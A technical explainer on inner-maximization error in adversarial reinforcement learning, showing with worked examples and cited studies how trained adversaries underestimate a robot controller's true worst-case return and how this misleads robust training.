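# Inner-maximization error in disturbance games: how far a trained adversary's worst case falls short of the true one

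## Disturbance games and the worst case they search for

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and power grids, usually in simulation because trial and error on real hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A controller that works in simulation can fail outside it, for example because the real floor is slipperier than the simulated one or a sensor reads slightly wrong. One remedy is to train the controller against an adversary, a second program that disturbs it as harmfully as a fixed limit allows. A controller that performs well under the worst allowed disturbance should cope with any milder one.

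This argument depends on the adversary finding the worst allowed disturbance. Most adversaries rely on an approximate search, which usually finds a disturbance milder than the true worst case. The gap between the two is the inner-maximization error. Apart from sampling noise, this error always makes the controller look more robust than it is.

### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

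The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a test task. Its state is a list of 11 numbers for joint angles and velocities, its action drives three joints, and its reward grows with forward speed. A policy, written π, maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network.

Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their expected discounted sum:

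J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. Some experiments instead use the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode of fixed length. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest J(π) in one environment with a fixed transition rule.

### Where a disturbance can enter

A disturbance game adds a second player, the adversary, written ν. At each step the policy picks its action and the adversary picks a disturbance, and the two together determine what happens next. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, so the game is zero-sum.

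The most literal disturbance is a push, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), where the adversary applies a force to the hopper's foot or to the middle of a pole that a moving cart must keep upright. They chose forces because errors in a simulator's physics act like forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force opposes the robot's motion at the point of contact. A walker trained on carpet while an adversary pushes its feet might therefore also be able to walk on ice.

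A disturbance can also enter between the policy's command and its execution, as when a robot arm's motor delivers a different torque from the one the controller asked for. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two versions of this game, a probabilistic one in which the adversary occasionally takes control for a step and plays the worst action available, and a noisy one in which it shifts the command at every step.

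Observation disturbances change what the policy observes but not the state of the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's GPS receiver, whose readings are noisy even though the noise does not move the car. Such disturbances cause harm only through the actions the policy chooses from false readings.

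Finally, the adversary can choose the transition probabilities from a set close to the simulator's own. This is a robust MDP, and the set is its uncertainty set. For example, a robot's torso may be heavier than it was in training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) tests its controllers with altered torso mass and friction for this reason.

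These categories overlap. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that tampering with actions or states in effect changes the transition rule, whereas tampering with observations changes only how the state appears to the policy. Observation disturbances therefore differ from the rest in that the policy no longer knows what state it is in.

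Every version limits the adversary with a disturbance budget. The budget is a maximum force for pushes, the probability of a takeover or the size of the shift for actions, and the radius of the uncertainty set for robust MDPs. For observations, it is the largest permitted change to any reading; Zhang and colleagues used 0.075 for the hopper and 0.15 for a four-legged robot with a 111-number state. Papers often write the budget as B(s), the set of disturbances that the adversary may use in state s.

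A worst case is meaningful only for a stated adversary budget. With a budget of zero, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. As Pinto and colleagues note, a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task, and training becomes unstable well before that point. Schott and colleagues describe the limit of a very large uncertainty set, where the policy can do no better than give every action equal probability.

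### The robust value

Write J(π, ν) for the return when policy π meets adversary ν. The robust value of π is the lowest return that any adversary within the budget can force on it:

V(π) = min over ν of J(π, ν)

An adversary that achieves this minimum is a best response to π. Robust training looks for the policy whose robust value is highest, which gives the max-min objective:

max over π of V(π) = max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

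*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) computes these quantities exactly in a small example. An agent has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The best ordinary policy earns 3. The adversary may interfere only in two regions, near the other two corners. If it can replace the agent's actions there, the same policy scores −160. If it can only falsify the agent's perceived position, the policy scores −100. If it can directly move the agent from cell to cell, the score falls only to 0, because the agent walks straight back out of the lava.

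The defence algorithm found another path, which passes between the two dangerous regions and earns 3 whatever the adversary does. Both policies score 3 without an adversary, but under action disturbances the robust value is −160 for the earlier policy and 3 for this one.

Now suppose that nobody had solved this game exactly, and that a search for a harmful action disturbance had stopped at one that sends the agent into lava three times and keeps it from the goal. The return against that adversary would be −60. This is the found worst case. Writing ν̂ for the adversary that a search actually produces, the inner-maximization error is

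ε(π) = J(π, ν̂) − V(π)

and here it would be −60 − (−160) = 100. The error cannot be negative, since V(π) is a minimum over all allowed adversaries and ν̂ is one of them. Only an estimate of J(π, ν̂) from too few episodes can appear to fall below V(π).

The word "maximization" looks odd for a search that makes the return small. It comes from supervised learning, where training means minimizing a loss. Adversarial training of an image classifier minimizes, over the classifier's parameters, the largest loss that an allowed change to the image can cause. Taking the loss to be −J turns the robust objective into the same form:

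min over π of max over ν of −J(π, ν)

The adversary solves the inner problem, which is to maximize the policy's loss. Schott and colleagues write the objective both as a min-max over expected cost and as a max-min over return, two forms that differ only in sign.

In the max-min objective, the policy commits first and the adversary responds. Pinto and colleagues cite a result that the order makes no difference in their game, so max-min and min-max give the same value. That result applies to the full game, but a training run searches only among neural networks of a particular size, so the equality may not hold in practice. V(π) does not depend on this equality, because it is defined by the worst response to a fixed π.

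### Training the two players in turn

Engineers had the game before they had neural networks to play it with. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces robust reinforcement learning to H∞ control, a branch of control theory that treats disturbances as an opponent's moves. Its methods carry strong guarantees but become intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, is the method with which Pinto and colleagues took the idea to larger simulated robots. It gives up on solving the game and trains two neural networks in alternation:

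1. Start the policy and the adversary with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Let the two play a batch of episodes, keep the states, the policy's actions and the rewards, and use them to improve the policy. Do this a set number of times.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Play fresh batches, keep the states, the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and use them to improve the adversary, again a set number of times.
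4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Both players use Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which changes a network in small steps that should raise its reward. Pinto and colleagues ran 100 rounds on the pole-and-cart task and 500 on the others. They rejected the simpler plan of training against one fixed adversary because the policy could overfit to that adversary's disturbances.

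When the cart stood still and the pole already leaned, the trained adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the policy had to speed up further or drop the pole. A push against the motion, though more obvious, would have done less harm because the policy could have responded by slowing down. Someone designing disturbances by hand could easily have missed this strategy.

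With no disturbance, the best RARL policy averaged 5,444 on a simulated two-legged runner, compared with 5,093 for ordinary TRPO. On the hopper, RARL averaged 3,590 and TRPO 3,614. These scores show that robust training need not lower performance much when there is no disturbance, but they are not evidence about V(π), which requires a minimum over adversaries.

In step 3, the adversary gets a limited number of updates against a policy that is about to change again. Zhang and colleagues' alternating scheme for observation disturbances has the same structure, and in their experiments each player got one update per turn. Both methods keep an adversary that was reasonably good against a slightly older policy and improve it a little, without ever solving the inner problem.

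### What the adversary faces when the policy is frozen

The inner problem becomes much simpler once the policy stops changing. A frozen policy reacts to states in a fixed way, so for the adversary it is part of the environment, just like a joint or a spring.

For a push d, let W(s) be the lowest return that the adversary can force from state s onward. It satisfies

W(s) = min over d in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a, d) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a, d) W(s′) ]

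Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P is the transition rule. Because these probabilities are fixed, averaging over the policy's actions gives a new transition rule that depends only on s and d. Averaging the rewards in the same way and flipping their sign gives the adversary's reward. The result is an ordinary MDP with the adversary as its only decision-maker, and V(π) is the average of W over the starting states. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) use this reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to attack simulated humanoids. They add that a frozen policy is realistic, since operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

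With observation disturbances, the adversary chooses a false state ŝ. The weights become π(a|ŝ), but the next state still follows from the true s. Zhang and colleagues keep the adversary within its budget by heavily penalizing any ŝ outside B(s). McMahan and colleagues extend the reduction to an adversary that tampers with several things at once. They split each step into four sub-steps, one each for the state, observation, action and reward, and let the adversary move at each. The discount factor becomes the fourth root of γ, so four sub-steps discount as much as one original step.

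Under mild conditions, an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so a best response of this kind exists. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it without access to the frozen network's internals. In a finite problem like the grid, planning finds it exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states. That guarantee is of little help for robots, because dividing each of the two-legged runner's 17 state variables into just ten bands gives 10¹⁷ states, so the search again relies on neural networks and sampled episodes. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the adversaries they train this way.

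The policy, by contrast, faces a partially observable problem when a frozen adversary falsifies its observations, and it may need to remember past readings to work out its current state. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the adversary may tamper with observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute in general. Finding a given policy's worst case is therefore easier, at least in theory, than finding the policy with the least bad worst case.

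The reduction requires the adversary to see the full state, a condition that published experiments do not always meet. In the humanoid games of Gleave and colleagues, each player receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints but only the positions of its opponent's joints. An adversary with this partial view may miss the true worst case even after a perfect search, because a better-informed one could time its moves more precisely.

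The policy must also have no memory. If it carries information from earlier steps, it can react differently to the same physical state, so the current state no longer determines what happens next. Three of the four humanoid and four-legged games in that study used victims with recurrent networks, which carry such information. McMahan and colleagues show that the problem can be fixed for a policy that uses a finite stretch of its past by including the same stretch in the adversary's state, which gives the adversary a larger space to search.

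The adversary must also choose its disturbance afresh at each step, with no choice restricting a later one. In robust MDPs this assumption is called rectangularity, and Herremans and colleagues adopt it, as much of the field does, to keep the problem tractable. It is often physically wrong; a robot's torso, for example, does not change weight from one step to the next. An adversary that may change the weight at every step is at least as strong as one that must pick a weight and keep it, so for a fixed unknown weight the robust value under rectangularity is either exact or too pessimistic. A budget on the total force over an episode also breaks the assumption, unless the state includes the remaining budget.

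Where the conditions hold, the worst case for a frozen policy is a well-defined number that a standard algorithm can search for. Alternating training does not run this search. It stops after a set number of rounds, without checking that the final adversary is a best response to the final policy. Pinto and colleagues did afterwards train an adversary against each finished policy. This test can expose a weak training adversary, but it is also only an approximate search, so neither it nor the training run shows how far the final training adversary is from the worst one its budget allows.

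## Where the gap between the found and the true worst case comes from

A game with a single state is enough to show the error in numbers. A machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9. After each step, the adversary may shut it down for good with any probability p up to 0.1. Each further step then counts for 0.9 × (1 − p) as much as the one before, and the return is

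J = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p))

Without an adversary the return is 10. The harshest allowed adversary uses p = 0.1 and brings it down to 1/0.19, or 5.26, which is the robust value. Suppose that training stopped at an adversary that uses only p = 0.05. The return against it is 1/0.145, or 6.90. The inner-maximization error is therefore

ε(π) = J(π, ν̂) − V(π) = 6.897 − 5.263 ≈ 1.63

Someone who reads 6.90 as the worst case will think that the adversary can cost the machine 3.10. The true figure is 4.74.

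### What the adversary cannot express and what training did not find

The worst disturbance may lie outside anything the adversary's network can produce, because of the network's size and form or because of the information it receives. Or the network could produce it, and training never got there. Write N for the set of disturbance rules that the network can follow under some setting of its parameters. The error then splits into two parts:

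ε(π) = [ min over ν in N of J(π, ν) − V(π) ] + [ J(π, ν̂) − min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ]

The first bracket is the expression part and the second is the optimization part. Neither can be negative as long as the adversary stays within its budget. If a bug lets it exceed the budget, the found worst case can drop below V(π), and the comparison is no longer valid.

If the output layer of the machine's adversary cannot go above p = 0.08, the best adversary of this form lowers the return only to 5.81. Longer training could then remove at most 1.08 of the 1.63 error, and the other 0.55 would remain.

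In a real experiment, V(π) and both parts of the gap are unknown. A researcher can give the adversary a larger network or more inputs and see whether the found worst case falls. If it does, the earlier adversary was too weak. If it does not, the researcher learns little, because a larger N is also harder to search, and the optimization part may have grown by as much as the expression part shrank.

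Some attacks deliberately restrict the adversary to make its search easier. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes PA-AD, an attack on observations in which the adversary's network outputs a bad action instead of a false observation. A single step along the policy network's gradient then looks for an allowed false observation that pushes the policy towards that action. For the hopper, this means the adversary chooses 3 numbers instead of 11. But the single step can fail to find such an observation, so the adversary may be unable to cause some of the harm that false observations could do.

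### Sampling noise

J(π, ν̂) is an expectation, and a test estimates it from a limited number of episodes. A third effect therefore enters the published figure:

reported worst case = V(π) + expression part + optimization part + sampling noise

Noise can raise or lower the average reward measured under an attack. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes. One of their hopper policies was trained with SA-PPO, an earlier method that penalizes a policy whose actions change sharply between nearby observations. Their learned adversary held this policy to an average of 1,076, with a standard deviation of 791 between episodes. An older attack, Robust Sarsa, held it to 1,130, with a standard deviation of 42. The standard error of the first average is 791/√50, or about 112, which is about twice the difference between the two attacks, so these figures are too noisy to show which attack is stronger.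 Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes, which would reduce a standard error like this one to about 25.

Picking the lowest of many averages biases the result downward. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each policy and reported the lowest result. If 100 adversaries were all equally strong and each average had a standard error of 112, the lowest would be about 280 points too low by chance alone. This can make a policy look less robust than it is, and it hides part of the inner-maximization error. Running the selected adversary again on new episodes removes the bias.

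### Exploitability is a different quantity

A policy's exploitability is how far its robust value falls below the best robust value any policy can reach. If the best policy for the machine has a robust value of 6, the current policy's exploitability is 6 − 5.26 = 0.74.

A perfect adversary would correct the reported worst case from 6.90 to 5.26 and leave the exploitability at 0.74. Even the best policy, with zero exploitability, can have a large ε if a weak adversary tests it. No policy in this game has a worst case above 6, so the reported 6.90 cannot be right, but detecting the error requires knowing this limit.

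The literature mixes these quantities. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) defines exploitability as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the others keep theirs. In a disturbance game, the adversary's possible gain is J(π, ν̂) − V(π), which is ε(π). The policy's possible gain is the extra return that the best reply to this one adversary would earn. If the best reply to the adversary with p = 0.05 earned 7.5, that gain would be 0.6, and exploitability would be 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Exploitability is never smaller than ε or the 0.74.

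*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) measures a policy's robustness by how much training an adversary needs to beat it while it is frozen. Policies trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, lost on average to adversaries trained for less than 60% as many timesteps. Policies trained against a population of opponents took longer to beat. A policy can do well on this measure merely because its weaknesses are hard to find, and a test that stops after a fixed number of steps will then leave a larger gap ε between the worst case it finds and the true one.

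*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) calls a policy exploitable if new adversaries can still beat it, and finds that a policy trained against a single adversary was exploitable. This means the training adversary had not found the true worst case, so its ε was above zero. The result does not show how far the policy is from the best one.

### Too few updates against a moving target

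The simplest cause is that the adversary stops learning too early. If the machine's adversary starts at p = 0 and raises p by 0.01 with each update, five updates bring p to 0.05 and the return to 6.90, and five more bring the return to the robust value. The first update lowers the return by 0.83, the fifth by 0.46 and the tenth by 0.26. Because the curve flattens long before it reaches its minimum, a researcher watching it may stop the run too soon.

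Updating the adversary also adds substantial training time. Andam and colleagues found that alternating training in the style of Zhang and colleagues took 2.1 times as long as ordinary training with PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO, and that a version with the PA-AD adversary took 3.9 times as long. An adversary that falsifies observations directly needs one output for every state variable, so it tends to need more episodes when the state has more variables.

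Giving the adversary more updates does not help much if the policy changes in the meantime. In the humanoid games of Gleave and colleagues, the victims had learned by self-play, which works like adversarial training with copies of the policy as adversaries. New adversaries trained against the fixed victims reliably beat them after less than 3% of the victims' training time. The victims' self-play opponents had trained for much longer, but against a policy that kept changing.

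A trained adversary can fall short of the true worst case because the policy changes before the adversary adapts. In a simple example, the policy picks x between −1 and 1, the adversary picks y in the same range, and the return is xy. The adversary's best response to x = 0.1 is y = −1, and its best response to x = −0.1 is y = 1. If the policy moves from 0.1 to −0.1 while the adversary stays at −1, the return is 0.1 but the robust value is −0.1, so a small step by the policy has raised the adversary's error from 0 to 0.2. Martin and Sandholm describe the opponent in this game as having to relearn its response every time x changes sign. The policy changes x again before the opponent has relearned, so the two players circle the solution at zero without reaching it.

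In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, So et al. (2026) ran the same game with gradient descent-ascent, which RARL approximates with neural networks. The players' average positions converged to the solution, but their latest positions did not. RARL keeps the latest policy, so it benefits little from the convergence of the averages.

Robot policies also change a good deal late in training. Zhang and colleagues attacked saved versions of one hopper policy with Robust Sarsa. The policy scored 716 after a fifth of the training, 3,181 after four fifths and 2,244 at the end. That drop is several times the sampling error. Their other three robots scored higher at the end than after four fifths, so the drop is not a general pattern. Still, an adversary that had learned to attack the hopper after four fifths of the training would have faced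 a noticeably different policy at the end.

Freezing the policy removes this cause. In the number game, once x stops at −0.1, the adversary only has to move to 1 and stay there. The remaining causes can all affect a fresh adversary too.

### Searches that settle or never start

Training improves the adversary in small steps, so it can settle on a disturbance that no small change makes more harmful, even though a very different one would do more damage. Zhang and colleagues show two kinds of failure in a four-legged robot that scored 5,851 without an attack. Under Robust Sarsa it stopped moving and scored 284, and under the learned adversary it ran backwards and scored −1,140. The two-legged runner scored 7,094 without an attack, 85 under Robust Sarsa and −743 under the learned adversary.

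Once an adversary has brought a robot to a halt, small changes to the adversary's policy may only make the robot shuffle forward again. These runs do not prove that Robust Sarsa got stuck in this way, since it optimizes a different quantity, but they show that another attack can do much more harm than one that already seems to make the robot fail completely.

Robust Sarsa found a lower return than the learned adversary in 5 of 28 cases, covering seven kinds of policy on four robots, even though the learned result was the best of 100 to 200 adversaries. For one policy on a two-legged walker, Robust Sarsa reached a return of 3,239, compared with 3,663 for the learned adversary. When a second attack does better, the first attack's error is at least the difference between them. Here the difference is about 424 points, or 2.5 times its standard error. In the other four cases, the difference was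 smaller relative to the noise.

Some failures are hard for an adversary to find because its return doesn't change until they happen. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge only after 20 pushes in the same direction, and earns its full reward until then. An untrained adversary that pushes left or right at random will produce such a run about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt gives the same return, so the adversary can't learn that 15 pushes in a row came closer than 3.

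*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) addresses this by giving the adversary a bonus for exploring. Its four bonuses include one for visiting new states and one for behaving differently from before. Adversaries with these bonuses did more damage than the learned attack of Zhang and colleagues on nine tasks with sparse rewards (six locomotion, two navigation and one manipulation).

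Adversaries trained with the bonus also did more damage than the older attack on four locomotion tasks where the reward arrives at every step. This result is more relevant to the usual benchmarks, because it means that the older attack fell short of the true worst case even with a steady reward signal. Late in training, however, the bonus can distract the adversary from doing harm, and the method needs a correction for this on sparse-reward tasks.

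A similar problem arises when the adversary picks the conditions of an episode once, at the start. In work by So and colleagues, the policy gets a reward of −1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. Finding the exact worst condition is intractable, so they draw a batch of candidates and use a neural network to estimate which is worst. If only one condition is dangerous and each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it, a batch of 100 will include it less than 10% of the time. In their driving task, the rare condition was a start from which the car had to overtake through a tight gap. A rival training method seldom sampled this start, and the resulting policy crashed there.

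### Poor critics and badly set hyperparameters

Many attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come from a given state, often for a given action. At each step they choose the disturbance that leads to the action with the lowest estimate. This takes much less compute than training an adversary, but the critic's accuracy limits how close the attack can get to the true worst case.

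For an ordinary policy on the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues measured an undisturbed return of 5,687. An attack guided by a critic lowered the return only to 4,934. Robust Sarsa, which trains a separate critic for the attack, lowered it to 268, and the learned adversary lowered it to −872. Testing only with the first attack would have overstated the policy's robust value by at least 5,800 points.

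Sometimes a critic leads the adversary to raise the policy's return instead of lowering it. The SA-PPO policy for the two-legged walker earned 4,487 undisturbed and 4,875 under the critic attack, with standard deviations of 61 and 30 over 50 episodes, so noise does not explain the rise. The budget always allows the adversary to leave the observations unchanged, so an attack that raises the return is worse than no attack.

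Attacks guided by the policy's critic likely fall short for two reasons. The critic learns from the states that the policy visits in training, so its estimates for unusual states and actions can be arbitrary. It also usually predicts the return for a future without disturbances, whereas a dangerous adversary uses early disturbances to set up harm at later steps. A learned adversary normally has its own critic, which is used to judge whether a disturbance did better than expected. Errors in this critic do not determine the final result, but they make each update noisier and the search slower.

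Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, also affect the gap. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rates of the adversary and its critic, and a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Too low a rate can leave the adversary only partly trained when its updates run out, and too high a rate can make it unstable. Andam and colleagues found that the strongest settings against one defence are often weak against another, so settings that worked in an earlier study are weak evidence of what will work against a new policy.

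### An adversary without memory

An adversary that sees only the current physical state cannot track what a policy with memory has stored. Suppose the physical state never changes and the adversary can make a sensor read either high or low. The policy compares each reading with the previous one. It earns 1 on the first step and on every later step where the two match, and 0 when they differ.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no disturbance, the return is again 10. An adversary with memory alternates high and low, so the policy earns only the first reward and the robust value is 1. An adversary without memory is in the same situation at every step and can do no better than toss a coin. Half the readings match by chance, and the return is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The error of 4.5 belongs entirely to the expression part, so no amount of training will reduce it.

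Zhang and colleagues therefore used a recurrent adversary, which has memory, against their recurrent policies. This enlarges N and makes the search harder. Robust Sarsa beat their learned adversary in five cases, four of which involved recurrent policies, although only 12 of the 28 cases overall did. With so few cases and so much noise, this is weak evidence that the recurrent adversaries had not finished learning. A partial view of the state, like that of the adversaries in the humanoid games, limits an adversary in the same way as a lack of memory.

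### A bug that several codebases inherited

A search can also be weak because its code does not do what the paper describes. Andam and colleagues report such a case in the penalty behind SA-PPO. For each state s that the policy visits, the method looks for the allowed false observation s̃ that changes the policy's action most, and it penalizes the policy for the size of that change. The policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed variance σᵢ² for each action coordinate i. The size of the change is

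R(s̃) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

Finding the largest R is an inner maximization for one state at a time, so its error differs from ε(π), which concerns the return over a whole episode. The two are connected because the drop in return under the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. A search that underestimates this change will therefore make a vulnerable policy look smooth.

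The search starts at the true observation, s̃ = s, and climbs the gradient of R. This gradient is a sum of the differences μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s), each multiplied by the slope of μᵢ and divided by its variance. At s every difference is zero, so the gradient is zero however steep the policy is, and plain gradient ascent does not move. R is never negative and equals zero at s, so the search is stuck at a minimum of R. The effect resembles gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients hide damaging inputs, but here the starting point causes it.

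Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step, which pushes the search off the flat spot, but the original code for the penalty has a faulty noise term. SA-PPO also raises the disturbance budget gradually from zero during training. Each step's size is the current budget divided by the number of steps, so the steps are tiny early in training. Andam and colleagues conclude that the faulty search is nearly the same as plain gradient ascent at that stage.

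Small steps can leave the search far short of the worst case. Take a policy with one input, one action, a variance of 1 and a mean action of three times the input. The gradient of R is then nine times the distance from s. With the hopper's full budget of 0.075 and ten steps of size 0.0075, each step lengthens the distance by less than 7%. If noise first moves the search to a distance of 0.001, the search ends near 0.0019, while R is largest at 0.075. The R it finds is therefore about 1,500 times too small. Early in the schedule, when the budget and step size are a tenth as large, all ten steps together lengthen the distance by only 7%.

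The mistake spread when researchers built new methods on old code. Zhang and colleagues' code for alternating training extends the SA-PPO code, and a later method, WocaR-RL, extends theirs. Zhang and colleagues' best policies combined alternating training, a recurrent network and the SA-PPO penalty, with a Langevin search of only two steps because the alternative took too much computation for recurrent networks. Those policies probably trained with the faulty step. The penalty still raised the four-legged robot's return under the strongest attack from 716 to 3,765, though a correct search might have helped more.

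Andam and colleagues also plot how much a ten-step Langevin search misses by comparing it with a convex relaxation, which bounds how far each action coordinate can move under any allowed disturbance. The relaxation gives a far larger value for R, but that value is an upper limit and can be well above the true maximum. The bound for each coordinate is usually loose, and the relaxation adds up the worst cases of all the coordinates as if one false observation could cause them all.

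Suppose an upward shift of a sensor moves one action coordinate by 2 and the other by 1, a downward shift moves the first by 1 and the second by 2, and smaller shifts move both less. With variances of 1, the true maximum of R is ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5. The relaxation combines the largest movement of each coordinate, which gives ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. If a search finds 0.5, the plot shows a gap of 3.5. The search falls short of the true maximum by 2.0, and the relaxation exceeds it by 1.5, but the real plot does not separate these two errors.

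Its third line, for power iteration, does help. Power iteration starts from a random direction instead of from s, so its first gradient is not zero. After one step it found a larger R than the Langevin search did after ten. Both methods evaluate R at actual false observations, so the difference is due entirely to error in the Langevin search, not to slack. The comparison is of R, not the return, so it does not give the size of ε(π) for any policy trained with this search.

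## What a weak adversary does to the policy being trained

In adversarial training, the worst case the adversary finds determines which policy the training produces, as well as describing the finished policy. When the adversary misses a failure, the training objective doesn't penalize the policy for it.

### Choosing a policy by its found worst case

Write ν̂(π) for the adversary that the search produces against policy π. Training should look for the policy with the highest V(π), but it can only observe the found worst case, which by the definition of the error is

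J(π, ν̂(π)) = V(π) + ε(π)

Training therefore tries to maximize this sum. A change to the policy can raise the sum by making the policy more robust, which raises V, or by making its failures harder for this particular search to find, which raises ε. We can't tell which happened from the worst case the search finds.

There is a limit to the harm. Let π* be the policy with the highest robust value and π̂ the one with the highest found worst case. Since π̂ has the higher found worst case,

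V(π̂) + ε(π̂) ≥ V(π*) + ε(π*)

and rearranging gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε(π̂) − ε(π*)

The left side is the exploitability of π̂, the robust value lost by choosing it. Because ε(π*) cannot be negative, this loss is at most ε(π̂), which is at most the largest error the search makes on any policy. If training does not fully maximize the worst-case value that the search finds, the shortfall adds to the bound.

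Only the difference between the two errors matters. If the search overstates every policy's worst case by 30, the right side is zero and training still picks the best policy. A search with an error of 2 on most policies and 40 on a few can do much more harm, because training tends to move towards those few. For the same reason, a small average error over a sample of policies is weak evidence that the error is small on the policy training ends up with.

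Suppose an adversary pushes a robot ten times, each time to the left or right, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Policy A returns 100 against every sequence except one, against which it returns 0. Policy B returns 80 against half of the sequences and more against the rest. The robust value is 0 for A and 80 for B.

An adversary that tries 200 random sequences will almost certainly find B's worst case. It misses A's failure with probability (1023/1024)²⁰⁰, or 0.82, so the worst case it finds for A is 100 in 82% of tests and 0 in the others. A's average is therefore 82, and choosing the policy with the higher average means picking A over B, which scores 80. This reduces robust value by 80, close to the bound of 82, so the bound is nearly tight here.

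With 229 sequences instead of 200, A's average would fall just below 80 and B would win. If the adversary had twenty pushes instead of ten, it would need about 234,000 sequences to reverse the choice.

Training also considers many policies, which raises the chance that the adversary misses a failure in at least one of them. Suppose training passes through 50 policies like A, each with a different fatal sequence, and a better adversary finds each sequence independently with probability 90%. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and a policy whose fatal sequence is missed gets the top score.

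Testing the same policy repeatedly helps only while the same disturbance sequence remains fatal. If the adversary tries 200 new sequences against A in each of five rounds, it has a 0.38 probability of missing the failure in all five. Once it finds the fatal sequence, an update that makes a different sequence fatal instead raises A's return against the adversary just as much as an update that removes the failure. After the first kind of update, the adversary has to start its search again. Image classifiers trained against a weak attack can fail in a similar way, known as catastrophic overfitting.

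Such reversals also occur with simulated robots. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested an ordinary PPO policy and an adversarially trained one on four robots, using six attacks on the observations. On the four-legged robot, the ordinary policy scored 4,696 under the attack guided by a critic, and the adversarially trained one scored 1,976. Under the strongest of the six attacks, the scores were −3,107 and 1,648. The critic attack therefore overstated the worst-case score by at least 7,803 for the ordinary policy and at least 328 for the other, which reversed their ranking. The ranking also reversed on the walker and the two-legged runner, but not on the hopper, where the critic attack already ranked the adversarially trained policy higher. These tests used finished policies, but training that relied on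 the critic attack would compare policies by the same misleading scores.

### The gradient that adversarial training assumes

Rather than comparing finished policies, training usually changes the parameters θ of one policy in small steps, each in a direction that should raise the return. In robust training, each step should raise V, which is a minimum over many adversaries, each with its own gradient. Danskin's theorem shows which of these gradients matter.

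The version for a minimum appears in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019). It has two conditions. The allowed adversaries must form a compact set (closed and bounded, so that a worst one exists), and the return J(θ, ν) must have a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and ν. V then has a slope in every direction d:

slope of V along d = min over ν in N*(θ) of d · ∇J(θ, ν)

Here ∇J is the gradient in θ with the adversary held fixed, and N*(θ) is the set of best responses to the policy. If there is only one best response, the gradient of V is the gradient of J against that adversary. A training method can then find the best response, freeze it and improve the policy against it. This is the reasoning behind the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues.

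It may seem wrong to freeze the adversary, since its best response changes whenever the policy does. A small game shows why this does no harm. The policy has one setting θ, the adversary has one setting ν, both lie between 0 and 5, and the return is

J(θ, ν) = 2θ − θ²/2 + (ν − θ)²/2

The best response is ν = θ, so V = 2θ − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = 2. The slope of V is 2 − θ. With ν held fixed, the slope of J in θ is 2 − θ − (ν − θ), which is also 2 − θ at the best response. The slopes match because the best response minimizes J over ν, so a small change in ν makes no first-order difference to the return.

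In practice, Danskin's conditions are only partly met. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on image generators that train against an adversary, points out that these conditions guarantee a slope in each direction but not a gradient. Many neural networks also have kinks, where the return has no gradient in θ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) handles kinks with a more general version of the theorem, but this still requires at least one exact best response, which no search over neural-network adversaries can guarantee finding.

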